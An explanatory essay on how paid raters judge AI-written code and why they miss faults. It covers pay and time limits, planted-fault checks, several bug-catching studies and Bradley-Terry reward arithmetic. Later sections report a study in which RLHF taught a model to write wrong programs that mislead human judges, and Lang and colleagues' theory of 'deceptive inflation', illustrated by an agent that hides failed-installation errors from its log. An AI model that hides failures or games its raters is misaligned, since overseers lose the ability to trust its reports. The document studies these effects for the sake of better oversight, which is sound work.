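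General rules can also discourage a rater from using her own tools. Outlier's *Community Guidelines* require workers to complete tasks without bots, scripts or third-party tools unless specifically required. The rule seems meant to stop people from automating their ratings, but read literally, it could cover the code editor on a rater's own computer, and a cautious rater might avoid using it for fear of losing her account. Even with permission, she would need to install the right libraries and run unknown code on a machine that probably also holds her private files.

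Other tools are designed for reading the agent's work. Potato's *Coding Agent Annotation* describes a free program that shows raters an agent's commands, edits and terminal output. In its example, the agent runs a set of login tests and the rater sees "4 passed". The program can import sessions from Claude Code and other agents. But the output of each command is an optional field, so a project could load traces without outputs. Its raters would then see that the agent ran the tests but not whether they passed.

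Some projects spare raters the setup by giving them logs of an earlier run. In *SWE-Cycle*, Guan, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 489 programming problems and a judge, SWE-Judge, that can run code. Three full-time annotators with more than two years of Python experience checked the judge's verdicts on 946 cases by comparing the problem description, a reference solution, the agent's patch and the logs from running it. They managed about one task an hour, so 946 cases would take about 118 eight-hour days. Guan and colleagues don't mention annotators rerunning the patch.

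An hour is long enough to read a patch and its logs carefully. But logs cover only the tests that someone chose to run, and an annotator can find a fault those tests missed only by reading the code. In the study's 482 cases with a score for how the agent's code performed when run, the annotators' score always matched SWE-Judge's. Both scores probably came from much the same test results, so the match is good evidence that SWE-Judge reads logs correctly but weaker evidence that the code worked.

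Human reviewers also decided 371 cases in which SWE-Judge and an ordinary testing script had reached different verdicts. Before recording their own verdicts, they read SWE-Judge's verdict and reasoning, along with a language model's analysis, and they consulted the logs when reading wasn't enough. They sided with SWE-Judge 366 times. SWE-Judge may have been right in those cases, since many of the scripts had failed for trivial reasons, but the procedure was weak because people also tend to agree with a well-argued opinion they have just read.

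The table compares the ratings and reviews for which the most detail is available.

| Source | What raters can use | Time or pay | What raters hand in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, code ratings | Two replies, web search | No limit stated | Scores, written reasons |
| Mercor, sample guidelines | Several replies | No limit stated | Ranking, written reasons |
| OpenAI, benchmark review | Problem, solution, tests, project's code | No limit stated | Scores, written reasons, confidence |
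| *Project Ohm Handshake Ai Overview* | Two replies | $75 an hour | Scores, written reasons |
| *Project Watt Handshake Ai Extraction* | Six replies | At most three hours per task | Scores, a reason for each, ranking |
| Guan and colleagues | Patch, reference solution, logs | About one hour per task | Scores or verdict |

None of these descriptions includes a requirement to submit output, a screenshot or any other proof that the rater ran something herself.

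### Time limits and pay

Raters who are paid by the task rather than by the hour earn less per hour if they take time to test the work. Business Insider's *Inside the Unseen Operation to Turbocharge Claude Code* describes a project, run by the data company Snorkel AI, in which about 1,000 software engineers give feedback on Anthropic's coding agent. Two contractors said they earn $280 per task. At that rate, an engineer who finishes a task in two hours makes $140 an hour. If she spends a third hour testing the program, she makes about $93 an hour.

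She can afford that hour better than most raters. On 5 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* listed 350 open roles, typically at $35 to $140 an hour, with a median of $60. The site earns commissions on some of the jobs it lists, and people don't always earn the advertised rates. Pay varies widely between platforms. DataAnnotation advertises $50 an hour or more to programmers who pass an assessment of about an hour, while one Outlier page for programmers, *Coding Expertise Sought for AI Training*, gives an average of $16.25.

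A rater on hourly pay loses no money by testing, but a time limit can discourage testing just as a flat fee can. Project Watt gives raters three hours to produce 36 scores, each with its own justification. That is five minutes per score, with no time left for the ranking. A programmer who spent ten minutes getting each of six programs to run would use a third of the time before testing anything.

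The buyer also has a financial reason not to demand testing. Mercor alone pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Most of them probably don't rate code, but ten extra minutes of checks a day by that many people, at $60 an hour, would cost $300,000 a day.

The best figures on time pressure come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, based on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 interviews. More than half of the workers who get an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to complete the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time.

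The survey covers many kinds of data work, including rating Google's search results, and the median wage was $15 an hour. Experienced programmers paid $60 an hour or more may have less reason to rush. But if people feel they can't finish a reading task accurately in the time allowed, they would have little time to run programs under similar limits.

Setup time may go unpaid too. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, Outlier workers from five countries say that their hours in training and meetings are mostly unpaid. One language worker in Portugal estimated earning about $4 an hour once those hours were counted. The examples concern language work, and none of the workers mentions installing software. But if a platform treated installation like training, raters who set up software to check the work would mostly not be paid for that time.

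Higher pay doesn't remove the pressure entirely. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes experts who can earn $150 an hour or more but whose work is precarious. For *High pay, chaotic scheduling*, Bitter (2026) spoke to four contractors for Uber's AI training business. They earned more than they had in similar jobs, but complained of long hours and dismissals they couldn't understand. At least one of the projects involved AI replies in Google's search engine, so this isn't evidence about code either. A rater who can lose her job without an explanation might reasonably stick to whatever is measured under the instructions, which in the published ones is scores and written reasons.

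A more drastic shortcut is to have a chatbot write the rating. NVIDIA banned this, and Scale AI took measures to prevent it, though Wang and colleagues don't describe them in detail. Outlier also bans bots, but its page for the agent project offers contractors free access to GPT, Claude and other models, which they may need for their work on agents. The bans suggest that companies take the risk seriously, but these sources don't report how often raters use chatbots this way. A chatbot can easily write "ran both programs and found no errors", so a written reason is weak evidence that anyone ran them.

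### What checks on raters can detect

A company can catch careless raters by mixing tasks with known faults into their work and counting how many each rater misses. If a careful reader can spot the faults, the check measures care in general. To find out who runs the code, the company needs faults that are hard to see on the page but obvious when the program runs, such as a date parser that swaps the day and the month.

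Even then, it takes many tasks to tell which raters run the code. Suppose one task in twenty contains such a fault, raters who only read the code miss 60% of them, and raters who run it miss 20%. After 100 tasks, each rater has been given five planted faults. If the company flags everyone who misses three or more, it will catch 68% of those who only read the code and wrongly flag 6% of those who run it. After 400 tasks and twenty planted faults, flagging everyone who misses eight or more will catch 98% and wrongly flag 3%.

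A rater who judges short replies might finish 400 tasks in a few weeks. SWE-Cycle's annotators needed an hour per task, and at that rate 400 tasks would take ten weeks of full-time work. Many contracts end sooner, and Lambert gives six weeks as a typical length for a preference-data contract. Planted faults are therefore much less useful for agents' work, where running the result matters most.

A company could instead require a screenshot or the program's output. If genuine, this would prove that somebody ran something, but a rater could reuse an old screenshot or ask a chatbot to predict the output. Faking the evidence would be harder if each rater had to run the program on a different input. That still wouldn't show that she tried anything beyond the required input, and a rater who has met the requirement may feel that she has tested enough.

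Activity logs are harder to fake. A sandbox can record whether each program started, how long it stayed open and what the rater typed or clicked. This record can show that someone rated two programs without starting either. It doesn't show whether a rater understood what she saw, and it doesn't include anything she did outside the sandbox. If raters use their own computers, the company won't have this record unless it installs monitoring software on those computers.

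Many companies compare several ratings of the same item, which exposes raters who click at random. This doesn't help when most raters take the same shortcut, and it can lead to discarding the rating of someone who didn't. For each pair of replies, Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed most closely, on a scale from −3 (the first reply is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Suppose four raters read two programs and answer −2, −2, −2 and −1 because the first looks more polished. A fifth runs both, sees the first one crash and answers 3. The procedure keeps the three ratings of −2 and discards the only rating based on running the programs.

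If three raters answered −2, −2 and 3, the pair would be excluded because their answers differed too much. A single rater could also get a pair excluded by running both programs, finding that neither worked and marking both invalid. This filtering protects the reward model from some wrong labels, but it also removes some of the cases where testing made the most difference.

NVIDIA's raters had a weighted kappa of 0.897 on code, where 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute this to strict recruitment and quality control, and to the removal of outliers and strongly disputed pairs, which raises agreement among the remaining ratings. Raters could agree this closely whether all of them ran the code or none did.

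Second reviewers can catch different mistakes. For the first *HelpSteer* (2023) collection, which rated text, Scale AI had at least two people review each annotation in addition to automated checks. Mercor suggests that raters can review one another's work, for example by marking it "accept" or "reject". A reviewer will notice if a rater's reason contradicts the score, but to notice a bug that the rater missed, she has to look at the program herself, which takes nearly as much work as the original rating.

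A recheck is more useful when the reviewer doesn't know the first verdict. In SWE-Cycle, a second researcher rechecked 48 cases blind and found one error. With so few cases, the true error rate could be as high as about 11%. If the researcher worked from the same patches and logs as the annotators, the recheck would also have missed any fault that didn't show in the logs.

These checks are of little use if the company can't tell which rules a rater was following. Mercor advises customers to number each version of their instructions and record which version applied to each task. A buyer who, in the third week, started requiring raters to run the code could then separate the ratings made before and after the change. Comparing them would be a rough test of whether the rule changed raters' choices, though the raters would also have gained experience.

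### What the logs record

Published logs of raters' activity are rare. Those from public voting sites cover volunteers, and BigCodeArena's published counts don't show how often the code was run.

Guan and colleagues report how often SWE-Judge ran code, but not how often people did. When SWE-Judge graded agents that had set up a project, fixed it and written tests, it reviewed the code changes in every case. It ran tests in 45.7% of cases, checked that the software would build in 36.1% and wrote its own evaluation scripts in 34.6%. These groups may overlap, so it ran something in at least 45.7% of cases, and the true share could be much higher.

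SWE-Judge skipped the tests more than half the time, even though it always had access to the agent's working environment and doesn't get bored or lose pay by taking longer. The researchers explain that it ran tests selectively to avoid being misled by broken environments, and in some cases the agent's setup had failed, so there was nothing to run. Human raters would have met the same obstacles, so giving them a sandbox doesn't guarantee that they run the code in most cases.

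Raters of short code replies probably only read them in most cases. The public instructions don't ask for more than reading, raters have to submit reasons for their ratings but not the results of running the code, and extra time often costs them money. Skilled raters surely run some replies, especially short Python programs that look suspicious. It would be surprising if they ran the code in most pairs without being asked, but no published data rule it out.

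Raters probably run the work more often when it comes from an agent. The companies recruit experienced engineers, sometimes pay hundreds of dollars per task, and in at least one case ask them to stress-test the agent. An engineer who has asked an agent to build a web page will normally open it. She is less likely to run the whole test suite or try the features that the agent wasn't supposed to change, which is where the date parser's second fault would have appeared.

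If a company did publish a figure, its meaning would depend on what the company counted. If raters run half of all the programs they compare, they might run both programs in half of the comparisons and neither in the rest, or they might run only one program in every comparison, perhaps the one that looks more doubtful. The second habit could skew the comparison, because a rater who tests only one program will find faults only in that one and may prefer the other simply because she never tried it.

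## How many errors raters catch when they can run the code

A rater who can run a program may still miss its errors. Two studies from 2024 measured how often this happens, one with OpenAI contractors and one with students. The models that wrote the code are long out of date, but people's ability to find bugs has presumably changed much less.

### Bugs planted in ChatGPT's answers

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors review ChatGPT's answers to programming requests. The contractors came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT and reported a median of five years' Python experience. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline any item. They declined only 4%, usually because the item was broken or wasn't in English. The median review took about fifty minutes.

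To count missed bugs, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each bug as if they had just found it in a review. The contractors also ran a critic, a language model that writes criticisms of code, on each edited answer. OpenAI asked them to check that the critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, but didn't strictly enforce this. Other contractors then reviewed the edited answers. People who didn't know whether a person or a model had written each review judged whether it pointed out the inserted bug.

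The contractors caught about a quarter of the planted bugs, while CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI had trained on planted bugs of this kind, caught more than three-quarters. These figures are approximate because the paper shows them only in a chart. The training gave CriticGPT an advantage, but ChatGPT also caught many more bugs than the contractors without it, even though the contractors who planted the bugs had looked for ones that a critic sometimes missed.

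McAleese and colleagues read the human reviews to find out why they missed so many bugs. They think the main reason is that the contractors wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments. They also blame gaps in knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and think some of the bugs were just hard to spot. A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the right one, so the contractors' low score may partly reflect how little they wrote. A rater who suspects a problem can also give a program a low mark without being able to name the bug.

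The paper doesn't report how often the contractors ran the code. The result therefore combines contractors who ran it with those who only read it, so it can't show how much running the code helped.

The contractors had planted these bugs to be hard to find, so raters probably catch more than a quarter of ordinary bugs. The researchers also had a collection of mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself, but it contained only mistakes that an earlier rater had already noticed. Neither collection shows how much higher the true rate is for ordinary bugs.

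### Answers that raters had called flawless

McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on many answers from ChatGPT's training data that a rater had marked "flawless", to look for ordinary mistakes the raters had missed. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the criticism in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Contractors who reviewed "flawless" answers without any criticism gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

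The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of all the answers rated flawless were bad. The 6% seems to come from answers rated flawless in general, so part of the difference reflects which answers the critic picked out. Some contractors may also have believed a false criticism, and most of the answers weren't code. Even so, the researchers found hundreds of errors this way, and the 6% suggests that just asking a second person to look would have missed many of them.

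### People working with a critic

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which announced CriticGPT, describes early work to build such critics into the company's rating process so that raters could use them.

In the experiment, the contractors started with a review form that already contained the critic's comments. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. Their reviews covered more of the serious problems than those of people working alone. They also contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the critic's own reviews, but weren't more complete.

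On ChatGPT's own mistakes, other contractors preferred assisted reviews to unassisted ones in 60.4% of comparisons, and preferred reviews the critic wrote alone to unassisted ones in 62.8%. So the critic seems to have found most of the mistakes, while the person mainly removed false claims. Removing false claims is still useful, because a rater who believes in an invented bug will mark down a good program, and OpenAI acknowledges that this sometimes happened.

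The critics' help largely disappeared on hard problems. In another experiment by McAleese and colleagues, contractors saw two solutions to a difficult contest problem, one that passed the problem's tests and one that failed. They had twenty minutes to pick the right one and couldn't run either. Criticisms from a model didn't significantly improve their choices. The researchers suspect that they spent too little computation on the criticisms, since they had generated many attempts to get any correct solutions but only one criticism of each. This experiment measured raters' accuracy more directly than the others, and repeating it with raters who could run the code would have been useful.

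### Ten students, ten minutes per program

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) let people run the code and compared their verdicts with test results. They hired ten students of computer science or electronic engineering to judge programs that a small language model had written for algorithmic puzzles. Each puzzle had about 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

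The students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on test inputs they wrote. The researchers started with twenty students and dropped the ten who cheated or were careless in a training round, so those who remained were probably better than the average recruit.

The students were also paid for accuracy. A student who claimed to be certain earned $9 for a correct verdict and $1 for a wrong one. A student who claimed 75% confidence earned $4 if correct and $2 if wrong, and an "unsure" answer earned $2. Even a student who was only guessing could therefore expect $5 on average by claiming certainty, compared with $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by answering "unsure". The researchers wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against treating the confidence scores as real probabilities.

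Wen and colleagues studied how raters' accuracy changes once a model has trained on their approval. They didn't have enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they built a stand-in based on a pilot, in which the students wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and kept them simple, without large numbers or complicated text. The stand-in gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the puzzle's two simplest tests and 0 if it didn't. A test counted as simple if many of the model's early programs passed it.

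The stand-in imitated the students' verdicts well. Its correlation with them was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between one student's verdicts and another's (0.63). The verdicts correlated less with whether the program was actually correct (0.49).

The researchers then trained the model on this reward and had the students judge programs it wrote before and after training, without telling them which were which.

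| Students' performance | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs accepted as correct | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

After the model was trained, the students' approval of its programs rose by 14.3 percentage points, although the programs were correct only slightly more often. The share of wrong programs they accepted, the false positive rate, rose by 18.3 points. To make that comparison fair, the researchers counted only puzzles that the model got wrong both before and after training.

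The students already accepted nearly three in ten wrong programs before the training, when the model had not yet been rewarded for satisfying them. After the training, their verdicts were only slightly more accurate than random guessing. They spent a little longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety, so they were not putting in less effort.

### How the programs changed

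Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a student wrote, but afterwards they could pass all of the three to five tests a student tried. The model had never seen the students' tests, but it had learned to pass tests like them.

In one puzzle, cinema tickets cost 25 rubles. Each customer in the queue has a single 25, 50 or 100 ruble note, and the program must decide whether the clerk, who starts with no cash, can always give change. The early program looked up the notes of the previous two customers without checking that they existed, and the students spotted this by reading the code. The trained model's program included such checks. It was still wrong, but it passed five tests the students wrote, and they accepted it.

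The trained model's code was also harder to read. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and more tangled branches and loops. Students who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests, which the model was now good at passing. On one puzzle, the early program passed 58.1% of the official tests, but its layout was clear enough for the students to see that it had missed a condition. The trained model's program passed only 32.6%, but the students couldn't follow it, and it passed all three tests they tried.

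Some of this may come from a technical limit rather than the reward. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the training software cut off about a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. They point out that a model may learn to write dense code if the software cuts off longer programs. They also reran one of the study's experiments on answering questions about stories, where the cuts were much more severe. When they fixed those faults and used a newer model, training made the answers more accurate instead of more misleading. They didn't rerun the programming experiment or any of the human judgments.

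Wen and colleagues replied that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that the flawed rewards were deliberate. An appendix to their paper has a better defense of the programming result. When they trained the model again with a reward for passing all of a puzzle's tests, correctness improved and the false positive rate rose much less. If this run had the same length limits, which seems likely, the limits alone can't explain why the other model's programs fooled so many students. The limits also don't affect the students' results from before the training, when they already accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs.

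The study has other weaknesses. It had only ten raters, and although nine got worse after the training, the average increase in errors only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). The model had seven billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, and its reward never included human ratings. Algorithmic puzzles are also unusual work. Working out the right answer for a complicated input takes more effort than noticing that a web page is broken. But a puzzle is a single short program with a precise description, while many real requests are neither short nor precisely described.

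### Silent defects in 2026

A more recent experiment, reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to how people use coding agents. In it, 36 people completed six small Python tasks with an agent that edited the code for them. Participants could read and change the code, question the agent, and run the program on inputs of their choice. Before they could hand in a task, their code had to pass hidden automatic checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions.

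The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others, it had a fault that made the checks fail and a comment that explained the problem. In the remaining two, the code passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input.

Participants readily noticed the faults that made the checks fail. They found and fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the average depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose. In 34 of the 43 misses, participants rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

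The participants were users of an agent, not paid raters, and most described themselves as intermediate programmers. They had the advantage of an explicit list of requirements and only one function to check. Their confidence scores were nearly as high for missed defects as for caught ones, so low scores would have been little help to a company deciding which ratings to recheck.

### Running a program and testing it

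Dissanayake and colleagues report that people who ran the code still missed defects because they used generic checks, didn't produce evidence that would expose the defect, or in some cases misread evidence that did expose it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review of research on errors in long agent runs, also singles out the generic checks.

A good test uses an input for which a wrong program would probably behave differently from a right one, and the tester has to know what the right behavior is. In the date parser example, the agent's fix swaps the day and the month in dates in the old format, such as 2026-12-05. A rater who remembers to try that format might type 2026-05-05 and miss the error, because the day and month are the same. If she types 2026-12-05 instead and sees 12 May, she still has to notice that it should be 5 December.

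Simple arithmetic shows how little a few casual tests can reveal. If a fault affects a share f of all possible inputs, and a rater tries n inputs at random, then

chance of catching the fault = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a fault affects 5% of inputs, three random tests have a 14% chance of catching it. With 34 tests, the average number per puzzle in Wen and colleagues' study, the chance is 83%. But raters don't choose inputs at random. If they choose the simplest ones, as the students did in the pilot, they will do worse than the formula suggests, because even bad programs tend to handle simple inputs. A few tests can be enough if raters work through the requirements and pick inputs likely to cause trouble, such as an empty list or a date in another format.

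A company that logs raters' activity could save the inputs raters try and run them on a version of the program with a known fault to see whether those inputs expose the fault.

Testing well probably matters even more for agents than for chatbots. Agents usually check their own work, so the remaining faults are mostly ones their checks missed, and a rater who tries the same obvious inputs will miss them too.

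### Longer sessions

All three experiments used short programs. ChatGPT's edited answers averaged about 400 tokens, and McAleese and colleagues note that their study included no multi-file projects. No one seems to have published a measurement of how many errors paid raters catch in a long agent session when they can run the result.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small but important errors when they saw the usual detailed list of steps. A new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight of agents as spot checks and rules of thumb,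 not full reviews.

### What helps raters catch more

The evidence that more time helps raters catch errors is weaker than it looks. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. But anyone who finds a defect then needs time to fix it, which explains some of the difference. OpenAI's contractors took fifty minutes and still missed most of the planted bugs. None of these studies randomly assigned raters different amounts of time, though that would be easy to do. Ten minutes is surely too short for some programs, but extra time won't help a rater who has run out of ideas about what to test.

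There is better evidence for giving raters good tests. The visible faults in the same experiment show that people rarely overlook a failed check with an explanation next to it. A company could have engineers write a thorough set of tests for each task and show raters the results. But a pass may reassure raters too much. The silent defects had all passed a set of checks, and participants were confident in the defective work despite the warning that the checks were basic.

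Raters may also improve if they find out what they missed. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they resolved rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second. Everyone saw their results, so there was no comparison group, and practice may explain part of the rise. The effect of a visible failure also seemed to fade quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These counts are too small to give reliable rates. Still, companies that mix planted faults into raters' work could easily and regularly tell each rater which ones she missed.

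AI critics have the most direct evidence supporting them, at least for short programs, and they have improved since CriticGPT. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later OpenAI reviewer that can search a whole project and run its code. In tests with GPT-5, the reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms with these abilities than when it saw only the edited lines. The researchers added both abilities together, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from running the code.

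OpenAI built this reviewer for software developers, who stop using a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that catching a fault is worth 20 minutes of a rater's time, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm confuses her for another 4 minutes. On average, a critic gains her 3 minutes per comment if it is right half the time, but loses her 3 minutes if it is right a quarter of the time. For automatic checks during training, where no person has to read the comments, Trębacz and colleagues accept many more false alarms to miss fewer errors. A critic for raters has to balance missed faults against false alarms, because a missed fault can end up in the training data and every alarm takes up a person's time.

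Developers' reactions roughly indicate how useful such comments are. At OpenAI, developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), a study of 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects, found that projects adopted only 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI agents, significantly less than for people's suggestions. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because they cover different tools and a developer can fix a problem without using the suggested code. OpenAI was also assessing its own product. Neither figure measures whether raters who use such a reviewer give more accurate ratings.

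A person working with a critic may do no better than the critic alone. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. CriticGPT fits this pattern fairly well, since people made its reviews more accurate but no more complete. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a clean automatic review as a guarantee. Raters, like the auditors of automatic verdicts, could guard against this by recording a provisional score before they see the critic's comments.

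The evidence for using specialists comes from small samples. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the six beginners resolved 16.7% of the silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39.1% and the seven advanced ones 57.1%. Participants rated their own skill, and the trend was only just statistically significant. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so a company should probably recruit for programming skill rather than familiarity with the tools. The gaps in knowledge that McAleese and colleagues noticed suggest matching raters to tasks as well, because someone with five years of Python experience may not know the library that a program depends on.

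Specialists and long reviews are expensive, so it helps to know which items need them. McAleese and colleagues found that they were more likely to catch a real problem when they prioritized answers whose criticisms their reward model had scored highly. A company could use a critic this way to choose which programs an expert should spend an hour testing. It would also need to send the expert some programs the critic had passed, to find out what the critic misses.

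## What a reward model learns from a rater who sees part of the work

Suppose that when two pieces of work are equally polished but only one is correct, raters who read them without running them choose the correct one 60% of the time. When both are equally correct, the raters choose the more polished one 70% of the time. These invented numbers are enough to work out what a reward model would learn.

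In the Bradley-Terry model, if raters choose one output over another with probability P, the difference between the two scores is the log-odds of that choice:

score difference = ln(P / (1 − P))

Correctness therefore adds 0.41 to the score, and polish adds 0.85. If the two effects are additive, polished but incorrect work scores 0.44 higher than correct but unpolished work and wins about 61% of comparisons between them.

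Suppose the raters run the code and choose the correct piece 90% of the time instead of 60%. Correctness then adds 2.20 to the reward. Even if polish still adds 0.85, correct but unpolished work scores 1.35 higher than polished but incorrect work and wins about 79% of comparisons.

Collecting more ratings from the readers wouldn't have the same effect, because most of them share a taste for polish, and that doesn't cancel out as random mistakes would. If they had no such taste and chose correct work 60% of the time however it looked, a few hundred comparisons would usually be enough for the reward model to score it higher. Because they do have it, thousands more comparisons only make the reward model more consistently give polished wrong work the higher score.

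Not every rater has to run the code, though. With the same numbers, correct but unpolished work wins most comparisons once more than about 27% of the ratings come from people who run the code. Readers also favor correct work over incorrect work of equal polish, so an agent that can easily produce correct, polished work will learn to do so. The danger is greatest on tasks that the agent can't solve, or can solve only with a lot of effort, because polish is an easier way to raise its score.

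### Careful raters with an incomplete view

The raters in this example favor polished work. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that training can also go wrong when raters care only about the real result but can't see everything that happened.

In their model, an agent works at a task and the rater sees part of the record. Several courses of events could have produced what she sees, so she forms a belief, which gives each of them a probability. She then values the record at the average of what those possibilities are worth:

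apparent value = sum of (her probability for each possibility × its true value)

The rater's choices between records follow the Bradley-Terry model, with apparent values in place of scores. Developers normally train the reward model as if she had seen everything, so it learns the apparent value. Reinforcement learning then trains the agent to maximize that value, whether or not the true value also rises.

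Lang and colleagues measure the rater's mistakes with two quantities. If a run looks better than it is, its overestimation error is the apparent value minus the true value. If it looks worse than it is, its underestimation error is the true value minus the apparent value. Otherwise each error is zero. They average both errors over all of an agent's runs and use them to define two faults, each by comparison with a reference agent:

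- An agent shows deceptive inflation if its overestimation error and its apparent value are both higher than the reference agent's.
- An agent shows overjustification if its underestimation error and its true value are both lower than the reference agent's.

An overjustifying agent keeps a rater from underestimating its work, but does worse work as a result. In a post about the paper, also called *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang compares this to a child who has to vacuum the house and cleans whichever rooms the parents are in. The parents see all the cleaning, but the child gets no more done and is in their way.

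The main theorem compares an agent with the highest possible true value to an agent with the highest possible apparent value. It assumes that the course of events fully determines what the rater sees. If neither agent is best by both standards, the one with the highest apparent value must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the other.

The proof is short. Averaged over an agent's runs,

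apparent value − true value = overestimation error − underestimation error

An agent's apparent value minus its true value equals its overestimation error minus its underestimation error. The agent with the highest apparent value has a lower true value than the other agent, so this difference is larger for it. It must therefore have a higher overestimation error, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower underestimation error, which is overjustification.

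The result also depends on unlimited comparisons, raters who follow the formula exactly, and training that finds the agent with the highest learned score. Real training doesn't meet these conditions. Lang and colleagues consider their assumption about raters optimistic and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad. But the theorem doesn't give the size of the errors, which may be too small to matter for a particular job. An agent can be "deceptive" in this sense without intending to be, if it stumbles on something that misleads raters and repeats it because it scored well.

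### Two software installations

Lang and colleagues illustrate both faults with an agent that installs software. The rater sees a log of the output of the agent's commands, but not the commands themselves.

In the first example, the agent earns 1 point for installing graphics drivers. It may then try to install CUDA, software for running calculations on graphics chips. The agent gains another 10 points if this succeeds and loses 5 if it fails. It can also add an instruction that discards error messages. If the installation then fails, the agent loses a further r points because people dislike hidden failures, but the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after installing the drivers.

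An open failure leaves the agent with −4 points, and the rater can see that. When the log contains nothing about CUDA, she thinks there is some probability h that the agent hid a failure, so she values the log at 1 − h(5 + r). Hiding errors looks better than showing them if

h < 5 / (5 + r)

If r is 1, the agent learns to hide errors unless the rater is more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. If r is 5, the rater only has to be more than 50% sure to prevent this. The table gives the average points when r is 1, the installation succeeds half the time and the rater is 50% sure.

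| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Hiding errors is deceptive inflation here because it makes the agent look a full point better to the rater than trying openly would, when it is actually half a point worse.

More suspicious raters would solve the problem here, but not in every case. If CUDA installs successfully less than a third of the time, the agent should stop after the drivers, but no level of suspicion will teach it to. Trusting raters teach it to try CUDA and hide the failures, while suspicious raters mark down every silent log, even when the agent sensibly stopped.

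Suppose the installation succeeds 10% of the time, r is 1 and the rater's suspicion is 90%. Stopping is worth 1 point, but the rater values it at −4.4. An open attempt is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly. The agent therefore learns overjustification: it attempts an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything.

In the second example, the agent has installed Python and can also install NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful installation earns 5 points and a failed one loses 1. The log normally records only errors, so a successful installation adds nothing to it. The agent can turn on detailed messages, which show that the installation worked. Doing so lowers the score for a success by r points, because the rater would rather not read them. When the log contains nothing about NumPy, the rater believes with probability t that the agent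 installed it and with probability 1 − t that the agent never tried.

If p is the chance that the installation succeeds, detailed messages look better than skipping NumPy when

t < (p(6 − r) − 1) / 5

Above this threshold, the agent learns to skip NumPy and let the rater assume it is there. When p is 0.5 and r is 1, the threshold is 0.3. The next table gives the points for the NumPy part of the job under those conditions.

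| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value if t is 90% | Apparent value if t is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips NumPy | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs it quietly | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Installs it with detailed messages | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

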